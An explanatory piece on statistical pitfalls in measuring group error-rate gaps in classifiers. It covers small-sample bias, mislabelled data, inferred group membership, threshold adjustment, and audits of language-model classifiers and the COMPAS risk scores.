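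### Why the absolute gap comes out too large

The signed estimate D̂ is right on average because overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but the absolute value |D̂| is not. If the true gap is zero, some samples give +2 points and others −2, and both have an absolute value of 2.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that several common summaries of group differences have this upward bias. It follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of |D̂| is at least as large as the absolute value of the average D̂. If both groups have a true error rate of 15%, the average |D̂| is about 1.8 points with 500 people per group and 5.7 points with 50.

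The bias in the estimated gap is small when the true gap is large compared with the estimate's standard error. For the 4.5-point gap with 500 people per group, it is less than a tenth of a point. It matters most when auditors study small groups and small gaps, where they can easily mistake noise for discrimination.

### More than two groups

With several groups, auditors often report the highest error rate minus the lowest. This makes the problem worse, because the search for the extremes picks out the groups with the most bad luck and the most good luck. Suppose a test set has 1,000 people and the true error rate is 15% in every group. The difference between the highest and lowest measured rates would then be, on average, roughly:

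| Number of groups | People per group | Highest minus lowest, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 200 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 11 |
| 20 | 50 | 19 |

An auditor who splits the same people by age and then by language could therefore conclude that the model is more biased by language, only because there are more language groups than age groups. Lum and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with 5,000 people in up to 150 equal groups. All six summaries they tried were too high, and the excess grew with the number of groups.

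They recommend using the variance of the groups' rates, because its bias has a simple formula:

average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The correction is to subtract an estimate of the last term and report zero if the result is negative. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954 for a different purpose.

Bootstrapping the corrected estimate brings the bias back. A bootstrap sample is a sample of a sample, so its error rates contain two rounds of sampling noise and the correction removes only one. Lum and colleagues' *double-corrected* estimate subtracts nearly twice as much. They tested it on simulated data with 100 groups of 50 people, and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance:

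| True accuracy of the groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every group | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| From 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

The correction can change the conclusion of an audit. Lum and colleagues trained a model on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and compared its true-positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included it. The oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data. Dropping such small groups would also reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues point out that the audit would then exclude people who may already be marginalised.

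The variance does not show which group is worse off, so an auditor still needs the separate rates. Comparing them in pairs can also produce false positives. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and even if all ten true rates were equal, about two of the 95% intervals would exclude zero on average. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* cites a 2023 method by Cherian and Candès that treats such an audit as many tests at once and gives guarantees that hold for all the groups together.

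### Tuning a cut-off on a sample

A bank can usually find a cut-off that brings the gap in its own data to zero or close to it. The true gap at that cut-off is probably not zero, because the search finds a point where the true gap and the sample's noise roughly cancel out, and the noise will be different in the next sample.

In the equally informative example, the true equalising threshold is 0, where both groups have an error rate of 15.9%. With 500 people per group, the standard error of the gap at that threshold is 2.3 points. A bank that picks the threshold where its sample has no gap will typically miss the true one by about 0.16 in either direction, which leaves a true gap of around 2.3 points. Checking the rule on another 500 people per group adds more sampling noise, so the measured gap could easily be 3 points and will sometimes be 6.

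The bank should therefore set the cut-off on one sample and estimate the gap on another. If it reported the gap from the first sample, the rule would always look fair.

### Difference, ratio and sample size

The same sample also gives an interval for the ratio of the two error rates. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√[(1 − ê_A)/(n_A ê_A) + (1 − ê_B)/(n_B ê_B)]

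For error rates of 17% and 12.5%, the ratio is 1.36, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.84. Like the interval for the difference, it only just excludes equal error rates.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose a third summary, which is the number of people per group that a statistical test would need in order to detect the difference. The fewer people it needs, the more biased the classifier. Their formula is

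N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √e_A − arcsin √e_B)]²

The two *z* values depend on how often the test may raise a false alarm and how often it must detect a real difference. The published figures match z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 1.282, which correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. Other choices multiply every N by the same number, so they don't affect the ranking of classifiers.

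The formula uses the arcsine transformation because sampling noise depends on the error rate. An estimate near 50% varies much more than one near 1%. After the transformation, the standard error is about 1/(2√n) at any error rate, so the difference between two groups of size *n* has a standard error of about 1/√(2n). Requiring the difference to be z_α + z_β standard errors and solving for *n* gives the formula.

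For error rates of 17% and 12.5%, N is about 1,060 per group, more than twice the 500 in the worked example. If the true gap is 4.5 points, a 95% interval from a new sample of 500 per group has only about an even chance of excluding zero.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compare the measure with the other two by holding first the difference and then the ratio constant:

| Error rates | Difference, in points | Ratio | N per group |
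|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30% | 10 | 1.5 | 319 |
| 10%, 20% | 10 | 2 | 213 |
| 0%, 10% | 10 | Undefined | 42 |
| 20%, 40% | 20 | 2 | 88 |
| 10%, 20% | 10 | 2 | 213 |
| 5%, 10% | 5 | 2 | 463 |

The measure is a compromise between the difference and the ratio of the two error rates. If both rates fall while the difference stays at 10 points, N falls from 319 to 42 and the classifier counts as more biased, but if they fall while the ratio stays at 2, N rises and it counts as less biased.

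The five face-recognition models whose order reverses between difference and ratio show the same thing. These are their results on Asian faces, with rank 1 for the least biased:

| Model | Women missed | Men missed | Difference (rank) | Ratio (rank) | N (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.8 (5) | 1.73 (1) | 154 (2) |
| 2 | 18.4% | 5.6% | 12.9 (4) | 3.32 (5) | 101 (5) |
| 3 | 18.4% | 6.9% | 11.6 (2) | 2.68 (2) | 135 (3) |
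| 4 | 18.8% | 7.0% | 11.8 (3) | 2.68 (3) | 131 (4) |
| 5 | 10.0% | 3.2% | 6.8 (1) | 3.11 (4) | 214 (1) |

Model 5 is the least biased by both the sample-size measure and the difference, and model 2 is the most biased by both the sample-size measure and the ratio. On white faces, model 5 is the least biased of the five by difference, the most biased by ratio, and second by sample size.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues object to the ratio mainly because of how it behaves as classifiers approach perfection. Suppose a model makes one mistake on 1,000 people in one group and two on 1,000 in another. The ratio is 2. One more mistake in the second group would make it 3, and one fewer would make it 1, while the difference would change by only 0.1 percentage points. If the model made no mistakes in the first group, the ratio would be undefined. The problem remains even with the true rates, because two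 almost perfect classifiers can have ratios of 1 and 100. In both cases the difference tends to zero and N tends to infinity, which means no bias on this measure.

The sample size needed to detect a gap, N, is useful for ranking very accurate classifiers, but it doesn't measure how many people the gap affects. If a system checks 100 million faces in each group, error rates of 0.001% and 0.01% mean 1,000 mistakes in one group and 10,000 in the other. N is large because the gap is hard to detect in a test of ordinary size, yet the second group still has 9,000 more mistakes. An N calculated from a small sample is also uncertain, because it depends on estimates of the two error rates. If an auditor reports both error rates and the number of people tested, readers can calculate N or other measures of the gap.

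### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct wrong labels. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, study data in which earlier decision-makers marked some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. In one of their examples, this happened to 20% of the group's qualified members.

The same mistake can create an error-rate gap where there is none. At the bank's new branch, half of each group would repay, and the rule is wrong about 30% of each. Suppose the records wrongly list a fifth of group B's good payers as defaulters, whatever their scores. Of the 45 whom the rule approved, 9 now look like bad loans. Of the 5 whom it refused, 1 now looks like a correct refusal. For 100 applicants from group B, the figures become:

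| | True labels | Recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 5 of 50 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| False positives | 25 of 50 (50%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |
| Group error rate | 30% | 38% |
| Gap, with group A at 30% | 0 | −8 points |

If a random share *r* of a group's good payers have the wrong label, the group's measured error rate rises by *r* × *p* × (1 − 2 × FNR), where *p* is the share of the group who are good payers and FNR is the rule's false negative rate for the group. The better the rule is at recognising good payers, the more its measured error rate rises, because it disagrees with more of the wrong labels.

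The false-negative rate stays at 10% because the wrong labels remove approved and refused good payers in the same proportion. The approval rate doesn't change either, because it doesn't depend on labels. This fits Liao and Naghizadeh's result that rules trained on such data to satisfy demographic parity or equal true-positive rates still satisfy them on the correct labels, while rules trained for equal false-positive rates or equalised odds generally don't. With a different kind of label error, a different measure can stay the same. For example, if the records randomly listed some of group A's defaulters as good payers, the false-positive rate would stay the same instead of the false-negative rate.

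An auditor who knows *r* can correct the measured error rate. The records show 40 good payers in group B, so the true number is 40/0.8 = 50, and the measured error rate is too high by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8 points. But finding *r* requires correct labels for some of the same people, which a lender can't get for applicants it refused. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) calculates that estimating such a rate to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes 184 people from the group who are known to be truly positive. Even with that many, an estimate of 0.2 would mean that *r* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, and group B's true error rate anywhere from about 24% to 34%.

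### Guessing who belongs to which group

American credit card companies and car lenders have to show that they don't discriminate by race, but they generally can't require applicants to state their race. Regulators have therefore estimated race from surnames and addresses. They used this method to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics argued that the method exaggerated the disparities.

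Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain how guessing people's groups from where they live can exaggerate the gap. In their example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Each neighbourhood has 100 people, with 70 from group A and 30 from group B in the rich one and the reverse in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood would find rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

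One proposal is to count each person partly in both groups. Someone in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 of a person in group B. In this example, the weighted estimate of the gap is exactly 40 points. The weighted estimate is right in large samples whenever the outcome doesn't depend on group among people with the same surname, address or other clue.

Chen and colleagues studied gaps in approval rates, but the arithmetic is the same for any yes-or-no outcome, including whether the classifier was wrong about someone. Suppose it is wrong about 30% of group A and 10% of group B in both neighbourhoods. The table compares this with their two lending examples, the second of which has a lender that favours group B within each neighbourhood:

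| Outcome | True gap | Majority guess | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval depends only on neighbourhood | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approval depends on both | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Error depends only on group | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

In the last row, both methods miss most of the gap, and the weighted method misses more. Each neighbourhood's error count combines the two groups' errors, and neither method can separate them. On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that the weighted method tended to underestimate the gap, while the majority method usually overestimated it by an amount that depended heavily on the minimum confidence they required to use a guess.

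Without further assumptions, an auditor can only give a range for the gap, and that range can be very wide. In the last example, the auditor sees 24 errors in one neighbourhood and 16 in the other. All 40 could belong to group A or all 40 to group B, so the gap could be anything from −40 to +40 points. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) derives such ranges for gaps in approval, true-positive and true-negative rates. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) instead has the auditor calculate the gap under several assumptions about how accurate the guesses about group membership are. Its results also depend on the quality of those guesses, so a small survey that asks people directly may be more useful than a large set of records with estimated groups.

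### Testing whether an algorithm is on the frontier

An auditor may also want to know whether a gap is avoidable, meaning that some other algorithm could narrow it without raising either group's error rate. Such an alternative exists only if the current algorithm is not on the fairness-accuracy frontier. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, developed a statistical test of this:

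1. Estimate the two group error rates of the current algorithm and plot them as a point.
2. Mark the *improvement set*, which contains every point where neither group's error rate is higher and the gap is no larger.
3. Estimate the *feasible set*, which contains every point that some algorithm could reach with the same data. This requires estimating how likely an approval or a refusal is to be a mistake for each kind of applicant in each group.
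4. Check whether a straight line can separate the two sets.

Neither set has dents or holes, so a line can separate them as long as they don't overlap. If the algorithm is on the frontier, the sets touch without overlapping. Otherwise they overlap, and no line can separate them.

To look for a line, the test measures how far the improvement set extends in one direction and how far the feasible set extends in the opposite direction. Together these give the depth of the overlap in that direction. If the depth is zero in at least one direction, a line exists. The test finds the smallest squared depth over all relevant directions and rejects the hypothesis that the algorithm is on the frontier if that value is larger than sampling error could plausibly explain.

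In the skewed example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the common cut-off that closes the gap is not on the frontier, because a more flexible algorithm closes it with an error rate 1.2 points lower. The test should detect this with enough data, but noise could hide an improvement of that size in a small sample. Failing to reject is therefore weak evidence that no better algorithm exists.

Liu and Molinari expect the test to be useful in court. If a selection method disadvantages one group, American employment law lets the employer defend it by showing a business need. The challenger can reply that a less discriminatory method would meet the same need. Rejecting the hypothesis supports the challenger, but the alternative could be any rule, so a court would still have to ask whether an employer could reasonably use it.

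They use the same approach to ask whether the data are group-balanced, which bears on whether to ban group membership as an input, and how far an algorithm is from the fairest point on the frontier. *Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier* (Molinari, 2025) describes a later version that estimates the frontier with machine learning. Applied to algorithms used in hospital care management, it produced alternatives that were both fairer and more accurate.

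The original test needs everyone's true label. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend it to cases like lending, where the lender sees repayment only for approved applicants. Without assuming anything about the missing labels, they can sometimes show that an algorithm is off the frontier and construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups whatever those labels are. They measure unfairness in that result by the difference in approval rates, so it doesn't apply to the error-rate gap.

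One method of estimating the error-rate gap assumes that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with known labels are typical of the rest. Each known label then stands in for the missing ones. If a bank approved a quarter of applicants of some type, each approved applicant of that type counts four times. The method works only if every type of applicant has some chance of approval. A bank that refuses everyone below a fixed cut-off fails this condition, because it has no labels for low scorers. It could meet the condition by approving a small random share of them and recording who repays.

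## Experiments on datasets: where gaps come from and what adjusting thresholds does

The gaps in the normal-score examples had known causes, either different base rates or scores that were less informative about one group. With real data, researchers have to work out the causes. They change the training data, the training method or the thresholds, and measure the gap again on people whose outcomes are already recorded.

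### Bias, variance and noise

In their 2018 paper on discriminatory classifiers, Chen and colleagues split each group's error rate into three parts. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random sample. The *main prediction* for a person is the one that most of these models make. The *best possible prediction* is the one that would be right most often, given the available variables. The three parts are then:

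- *Noise*: how often the best possible prediction is wrong.
- *Bias*: 1 if the main prediction differs from the best possible one, and 0 if it doesn't.
- *Variance*: how often a single model's prediction differs from the main one.

Suppose 80% of applicants with a certain income and job history would repay. The best possible prediction is that they will, so noise is 0.20. If 90% of the trained models approve these applicants, bias is 0 and variance is 0.10. The expected error rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. This is less than 0.20 + 0.10 because a model that departs from the best prediction is sometimes right. The exact formula therefore multiplies noise by 2q − 1, where *q* is the share of models that make the best prediction. It also subtracts variance wherever the main prediction is not the best one, because the models that disagree with the main prediction are then making the best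 one.

With these weights included, and averaging over each group, the size of the expected gap is

|D| = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

A difference in bias suggests that the model is too simple to fit one of the groups, and a more flexible model may help. A difference in variance often means that one group has too few training examples. A difference in noise means that the variables predict the outcome better for one group than for the other, and only new variables can change that.

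The best possible classifier has no bias and no variance, so its gap equals the difference in noise between the groups. In the normal-score example with equal base rates, the lowest possible error rates were 15.9% and 30.9%, and the difference in noise accounts for the whole 15-point gap. A bank that wants to close such a gap without new information has to add bias or variance to group A's predictions, for example by tossing a coin between two cut-offs, which adds variance. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of randomising ethically unjustifiable in tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

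The word "noise" makes the difference sound more inevitable than it is, because noise includes anything the bank could have asked applicants but didn't. Noise is also hard to measure because every method of estimating it relies on assumptions about the data.

### More data or better variables

Chen and colleagues tried their method on the Adult dataset, which contains census records for 32,561 Americans. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. It did not have sex as an input. At a cut-off of 0.5, the results were:

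| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Earn over $50,000 | 30% | 10% |
| FNR | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| FPR | 11.1% | 3.3% |

The total error rate was 8.5 points higher for men than for women, plus or minus 6.9, even though the model missed a larger share of the women with high incomes. Much of the gap comes from the base-rate term. The model misclassifies high earners much more often than low earners, and high earners make up three times as large a share of the men as of the women.

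Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the difference in false-negative rates by 40%. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of still more data by fitting a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ to each error rate, where *n* is the number of training examples and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The curves suggest that the difference in false-negative rates would fall from 6 points to about 4, while the difference in false-positive rates would stay at about 8. Noise may explain much of the remaining difference. One method estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women.

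Better variables might therefore narrow the gap more than adding people to the dataset. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In other jobs, it missed 54% of the high-earning women and 46% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, but they did not test this.

They also predicted which of 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital would die there, using the clinical notes from each patient's first 48 hours. They compared five self-reported ethnic groups. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, even though White patients made up 71% of the data, and patients recorded as "Other" had the highest. Base rates were not the whole explanation either, since Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but had very different error rates.

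The differences were larger for some illnesses. When the notes were mainly about cancer, the error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients in the "Other" group. The learning curves suggested that more patients would not help, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories. The true range for cancer is probably smaller than 18 points, though. They chose cancer from 50 topics partly because its error rates varied so much, and each test set had only about 170 Hispanic patients with any illness.

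Adding data worked best for book reviews. The task was to predict the star ratings of 13,244 Goodreads reviews from their text, and only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The average squared error, used here instead of misclassification, was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The estimated noise was almost the same for both, which suggested a shortage of data. Chen and colleagues then kept the number of reviews of men's books fixed and added reviews of women's books. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's, so extra data can reverse a gap as well as close it.

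All three case studies assume that the recorded outcomes are correct and that new data would come from the same population, which may not be true of a system in use.

### Thresholds against changes to training

When better data aren't available, a developer can change how the model learns or set a different threshold for each group after training. Many papers propose training methods that are supposed to beat group-specific thresholds. André Cruz and Moritz Hardt tested whether they do, using 11,000 models, in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*.

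Most of their data came from the 2018 American Community Survey, which they used for five prediction tasks, including income, employment and public health insurance. Each task had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. A sixth dataset covered medical spending. The main comparison was between white, Black, Asian and other Americans. For each survey task they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of ordinary learning algorithms and fairness methods with 50 settings each. They measured accuracy and the largest difference between any two groups in either FPR or true-positive rate, so their criterion was equalised odds, not equal total error.

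Comparing such models fairly is difficult. Suppose model 1 is 82% accurate with a 20-point gap in error rates between groups, while model 2, which uses a fairness method, is 80% accurate with a 5-point gap. Neither is better on both measures. Model 2's result might also come from better underlying scores rather than from the fairness method.

*Unprocessing* removes this difficulty. It takes the scores from model 2, drops the fairness requirement, and finds the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy. If that accuracy is 81%, model 1 has the better scores. The next step is to adjust model 1's thresholds until its error rates also differ by only 5 points between the groups, and compare its accuracy with model 2's original 80%.

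For each dataset, Cruz and Hardt selected the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and set its group-specific thresholds for every level of fairness. This model matched or beat all the others at every level, within the margin of sampling error. On three of the five survey tasks, it came from a fairness method, so such methods can produce better scores, but developers can then equalise error rates with thresholds alone. Adjusting thresholds is also much faster, since one of the best training methods took about ten times as long to run as ordinary training.

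The size of the violation depended heavily on the number of groups. The most accurate model for income had a difference of 38 points across four groups, but 16 when the data included just white and Black people. Allowing a small difference can make the thresholds easier to use, because exact equality may require a lottery for every group but one. In one example, allowing a difference of 5 points made the lottery unnecessary.

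These results are strong evidence about tabular data, where common algorithms produce scores close to the best possible. In theory, group-specific thresholds should do well with such scores. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. Their method needs each person's race at the moment of decision, which a lender may not be allowed to use. The survey tasks also don't correspond to decisions that anyone makes about people. They left out COMPAS because other researchers had found measurement biases in the data and information about the outcome leaking into the inputs.

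### Models that became fairer by getting worse

Fairness methods did much worse on images. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for features such as "eyeglasses". The groups were people labelled male and everyone else. The fairness methods included showing the network more examples from some groups, penalising unequal error rates during training, and adding artificial images. They compared each method with the same network without it, averaging over 13 labels.

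Every existing method tested lowered accuracy for both groups. Accuracy usually fell more for the group that started with higher accuracy, so the standard fairness measures improved. This is worse than ordinary levelling down, because the worse-served group also loses accuracy.

Their explanation uses the same split into bias, variance and noise. A large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so bias is close to zero. Each image has only one recorded label, so there is no measurable noise. The gap on new images therefore comes almost entirely from a difference in variance. A fairness penalty calculated on the training images can't correct this, because the error there is already near zero for both groups. But it can shrink the gap by making the network worse, since random guessing gives both groups the same FPR and the same FNR.

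Zietlow and colleagues got better results with a method called g-SMOTE, which creates extra training images by blending similar faces that share a label. The table shows averages over 32 labels:

| Data and groups | Training | Overall accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Difference in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images, two groups | Ordinary | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
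| 10,000 images, two groups | With g-SMOTE | 89.6% | 85.9% | 24.7 points |
| 160,000 images, four groups | Ordinary | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| 160,000 images, four groups | With g-SMOTE, aimed at the worst group | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

With two groups, the extra images slightly improved accuracy overall and for the worst group, but they also widened the difference in true-positive rates. An auditor who looked only at that difference would have picked the less accurate network. The four groups in the lower rows divide each sex by whether the label applies, so each group's error rate is an FNR or an FPR for one sex. With these groups, the worst group's accuracy rose by more than 6 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6.

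Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by the error rate of its worst group and collecting more real data for that group. This is good advice for any classifier whose mistakes matter more than its rankings between groups. But their evidence comes from one set of celebrity photographs, so it doesn't show how large these effects would be with poorer images or a different population.

### Separate cut-offs for detectors of AI-written text

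Programs that detect AI-written text usually give each text a score from 0 to 1 and flag it if the score is 0.5 or above. A false positive can lead a teacher to accuse a student of cheating. Jung, Fuertes Panizo and colleagues (2025) found in *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* that a fixed cut-off of 0.5 flagged short human-written texts more often than longer ones. Among long texts, it was more likely to flag those in a "neurotic" style.

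FairOPT sets a separate cut-off for each of 15 groups of texts, formed by combining three lengths with five styles. The styles were personality traits that another model had guessed from the writing. Every cut-off starts at 0.5, and FairOPT repeatedly moves each one towards higher accuracy for its group. It stops when every group is accurate enough and the differences between groups are below a set limit.

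The test used nine detectors and 4,779 texts, with about as many by people as by AI. The measure was the *balanced error rate*, the average of FPR and FNR, which equals the group error rate when half the group is truly positive. The table shows the highest group's rate minus the lowest's, averaged over detectors:

| Cut-off | Highest minus lowest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every text | 55.1 points | 63.8% |
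| One cut-off, tuned to keep FPR below 10% | 56.0 points | 62.5% |
| Separate cut-offs for 15 groups | 43.4 points | 63.4% |

Jung and colleagues summarise this as a 12% reduction in the discrepancy for a 0.003% loss of accuracy, but the discrepancy fell by 12 percentage points, or about a fifth, and accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The remaining difference of 43 points between groups is very large. Some of it is due to chance, because sampling error alone would produce a difference of roughly 9 points with 15 equal groups of about 320 texts.

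The results varied greatly between detectors. The difference fell from 63 to 33 points for E5LoRA, but by only 0.3 points for DeskLib. One reason may be that Jung and colleagues learned the cut-offs from a single detector and applied them to all nine. The same cut-off can produce very different error rates in different detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures for eight detectors whose false-positive rates at a cut-off of 0.5 ranged from 0% to 99.3%.

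It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from having separate cut-offs. On one of the three datasets, E5LoRA's accuracy rose by 23 points, which suggests that 0.5 was a bad cut-off for that detector. A better single cut-off might have achieved much of that gain. *READER* (2026) offers some independent support for separate cut-offs, since most detectors in its tests were more accurate with a separate cut-off for each type of text than with a single one. But its cut-offs were the best ones for the test texts themselves, which favours the option with more cut-offs to adjust.

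None of this shows whether detectors wrongly accuse some groups of people more often than others. The FairOPT experiment groups texts by kind, and a school would need to know who wrote them to answer that question.

### Language models as classifiers

A chatbot that answers "hateful" or "not hateful" produces no score to compare with a cut-off. If its provider reveals the probability of each answer, a developer can use it as a score and adjust the decisions afterwards, as *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) proposes. Otherwise, the developer mostly has to rely on changing the chatbot's instructions.

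Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, tested both the plain instructions and a longer version on HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab. The plain version contained only the official policy on hate speech. The longer one added about ten rules that another model had written after studying mistakes on 480 training posts. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrongly labelled posts as hate speech, for groups with more than ten non-hateful posts:

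| Group mentioned | Non-hateful posts | FPR, policy only | FPR, with extra rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 11 | 82% | 64% |
| Africans | 23 | 61% | 35% |
| Muslims | 19 | 58% | 21% |
| Gay people | 29 | 31% | 0% |
| Refugees | 17 | 24% | 0% |
| Women | 29 | 14% | 0% |

The false-positive rate fell for every group, but the difference between the highest and lowest narrowed only from 68 to 64 percentage points. The counts are tiny. For posts about Jewish people, mistakes fell from nine to seven. On another dataset, similar rules raised accuracy from 73% to 80% but increased false positives on posts that mention such groups from 2 in 27 to 5 in 27. An improvement on one set of posts may therefore not carry over to another platform.

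Error rates can also differ between groups because the test contains different sentences about them. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this by using 421 sentence templates from the HateCheck test and changing only the group in each one. They tested four current models from Chinese companies, all with balanced accuracy above 95%, and compared each group's error rate with the average for the other six groups.

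Two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash. The models' explanations often described hostility towards women as personal dislike of an individual, but identical wording about another group as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but these changes could be due to chance. The definition didn't mention immigrants, and Hy4 missed more hateful sentences about them after it was added.

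False positives were different. On the full test, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. When the sentences were identical across groups, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Most of the mistakes on the full test were on slurs that members of a group use about themselves, which the test includes for only some groups.

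Moving a threshold on the models' stated confidence would not have fixed the gap for women, because that confidence was about as high for mistakes about women as for mistakes about other groups. Both moderation studies define groups by who is mentioned in a post, not who wrote it, so the results don't show whose posts a platform would wrongly remove.

### Whether newer models have smaller gaps

The evidence on whether the gap has narrowed is mixed. Wang and Song report that classifiers from 2021 made about twice as many mistakes on abuse against women as on abuse against other groups. Of the four current models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two hateful sentences about women and had almost no gap. But Hy4 missed about 9% of hateful sentences about women and 1% of those about other groups. That ratio of roughly ten to one is worse than the two to one for the 2021 classifiers, although the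 tests were not identical.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) used 18 language models to grade call-centre transcripts, and counted how often a verdict changed when only details of identity changed. The rate ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%, and was generally lower for larger models. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict in 6.3% of cases and was 81% accurate, while the older GPT-4o mini changed its verdict in 10.9% of cases and was 79% accurate.

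If the right verdict is yes or no and doesn't depend on identity, each of these flips means that one of the two verdicts is wrong. But flips in opposite directions cancel out in the error-rate gap between two identities, so the gap is at most the flip rate and may be zero.

The size of the gap can depend as much on the task as on the model. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), GPT-4o mini's true-positive rates for men and women differed by 5.5 points for income, 19.9 for reoffending and 0.6 for credit. A useless model can also have a small gap. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), an older language model labeled comments that mention Black people and comments that mention white people "toxic" at rates only one point apart. Its accuracy was 29.7%. Calling every comment toxic would have given an accuracy of 29.4%, the share of comments that were toxic.

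Even a current measurement can go out of date without any announced change to the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compared the funding that language models suggested for company founders on 14 September and 18 October. For Claude Fable 5.1, the advantage of founders with an elite background grew by about €34,000, although the model's name stayed the same. Four other models showed no clear change. The study measured funding amounts, not error rates, but an error-rate gap could shift in the same way, so a company that relies on a provider's model would need to repeat its tests.

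## Audits of systems in use: court risk scores, welfare checks and face recognition

Auditors of a working system have to use the cut-off set by the court, city or police force and whatever records of outcomes exist, whereas researchers experimenting on a dataset can choose the task and the cut-off. For the COMPAS risk score and Amsterdam's welfare algorithm, the gap in total error was far smaller than the gap in false-positive rates. For police face searches, which group has the higher total error rate depends on whom the police search for.

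### COMPAS

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, compared COMPAS scores with the later arrest records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method. They obtained the scores of people assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014 and looked up who was arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the company that sells the tool labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The journalists treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, so the cut-off was 5.

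They repeated the exercise with a separate COMPAS score for violent crime. The group error rates in the table follow from their counts:

| | Any crime: black | Any crime: white | Gap, in points | Violent crime: black | Violent crime: white | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 | | 3,178 | 2,265 | |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | +12.1 | 13.9% | 9.1% | +4.8 |
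| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% | +21.4 | 38.1% | 18.5% | +19.7 |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% | −19.7 | 38.4% | 62.6% | −24.2 |
| Group error rate | 36.2% | 33.0% | +3.2 | 38.2% | 22.5% | +15.7 |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high risk score for any crime. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones to have a low score. Each difference is about 20 points, but they nearly cancel in the total error rate, where the gap is only 3.2 points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.6). Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported the corresponding accuracies, 63.8% for black defendants and 67.0% for white defendants, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). An auditor who looked only at total error would have missed the two larger differences that caused the controversy.

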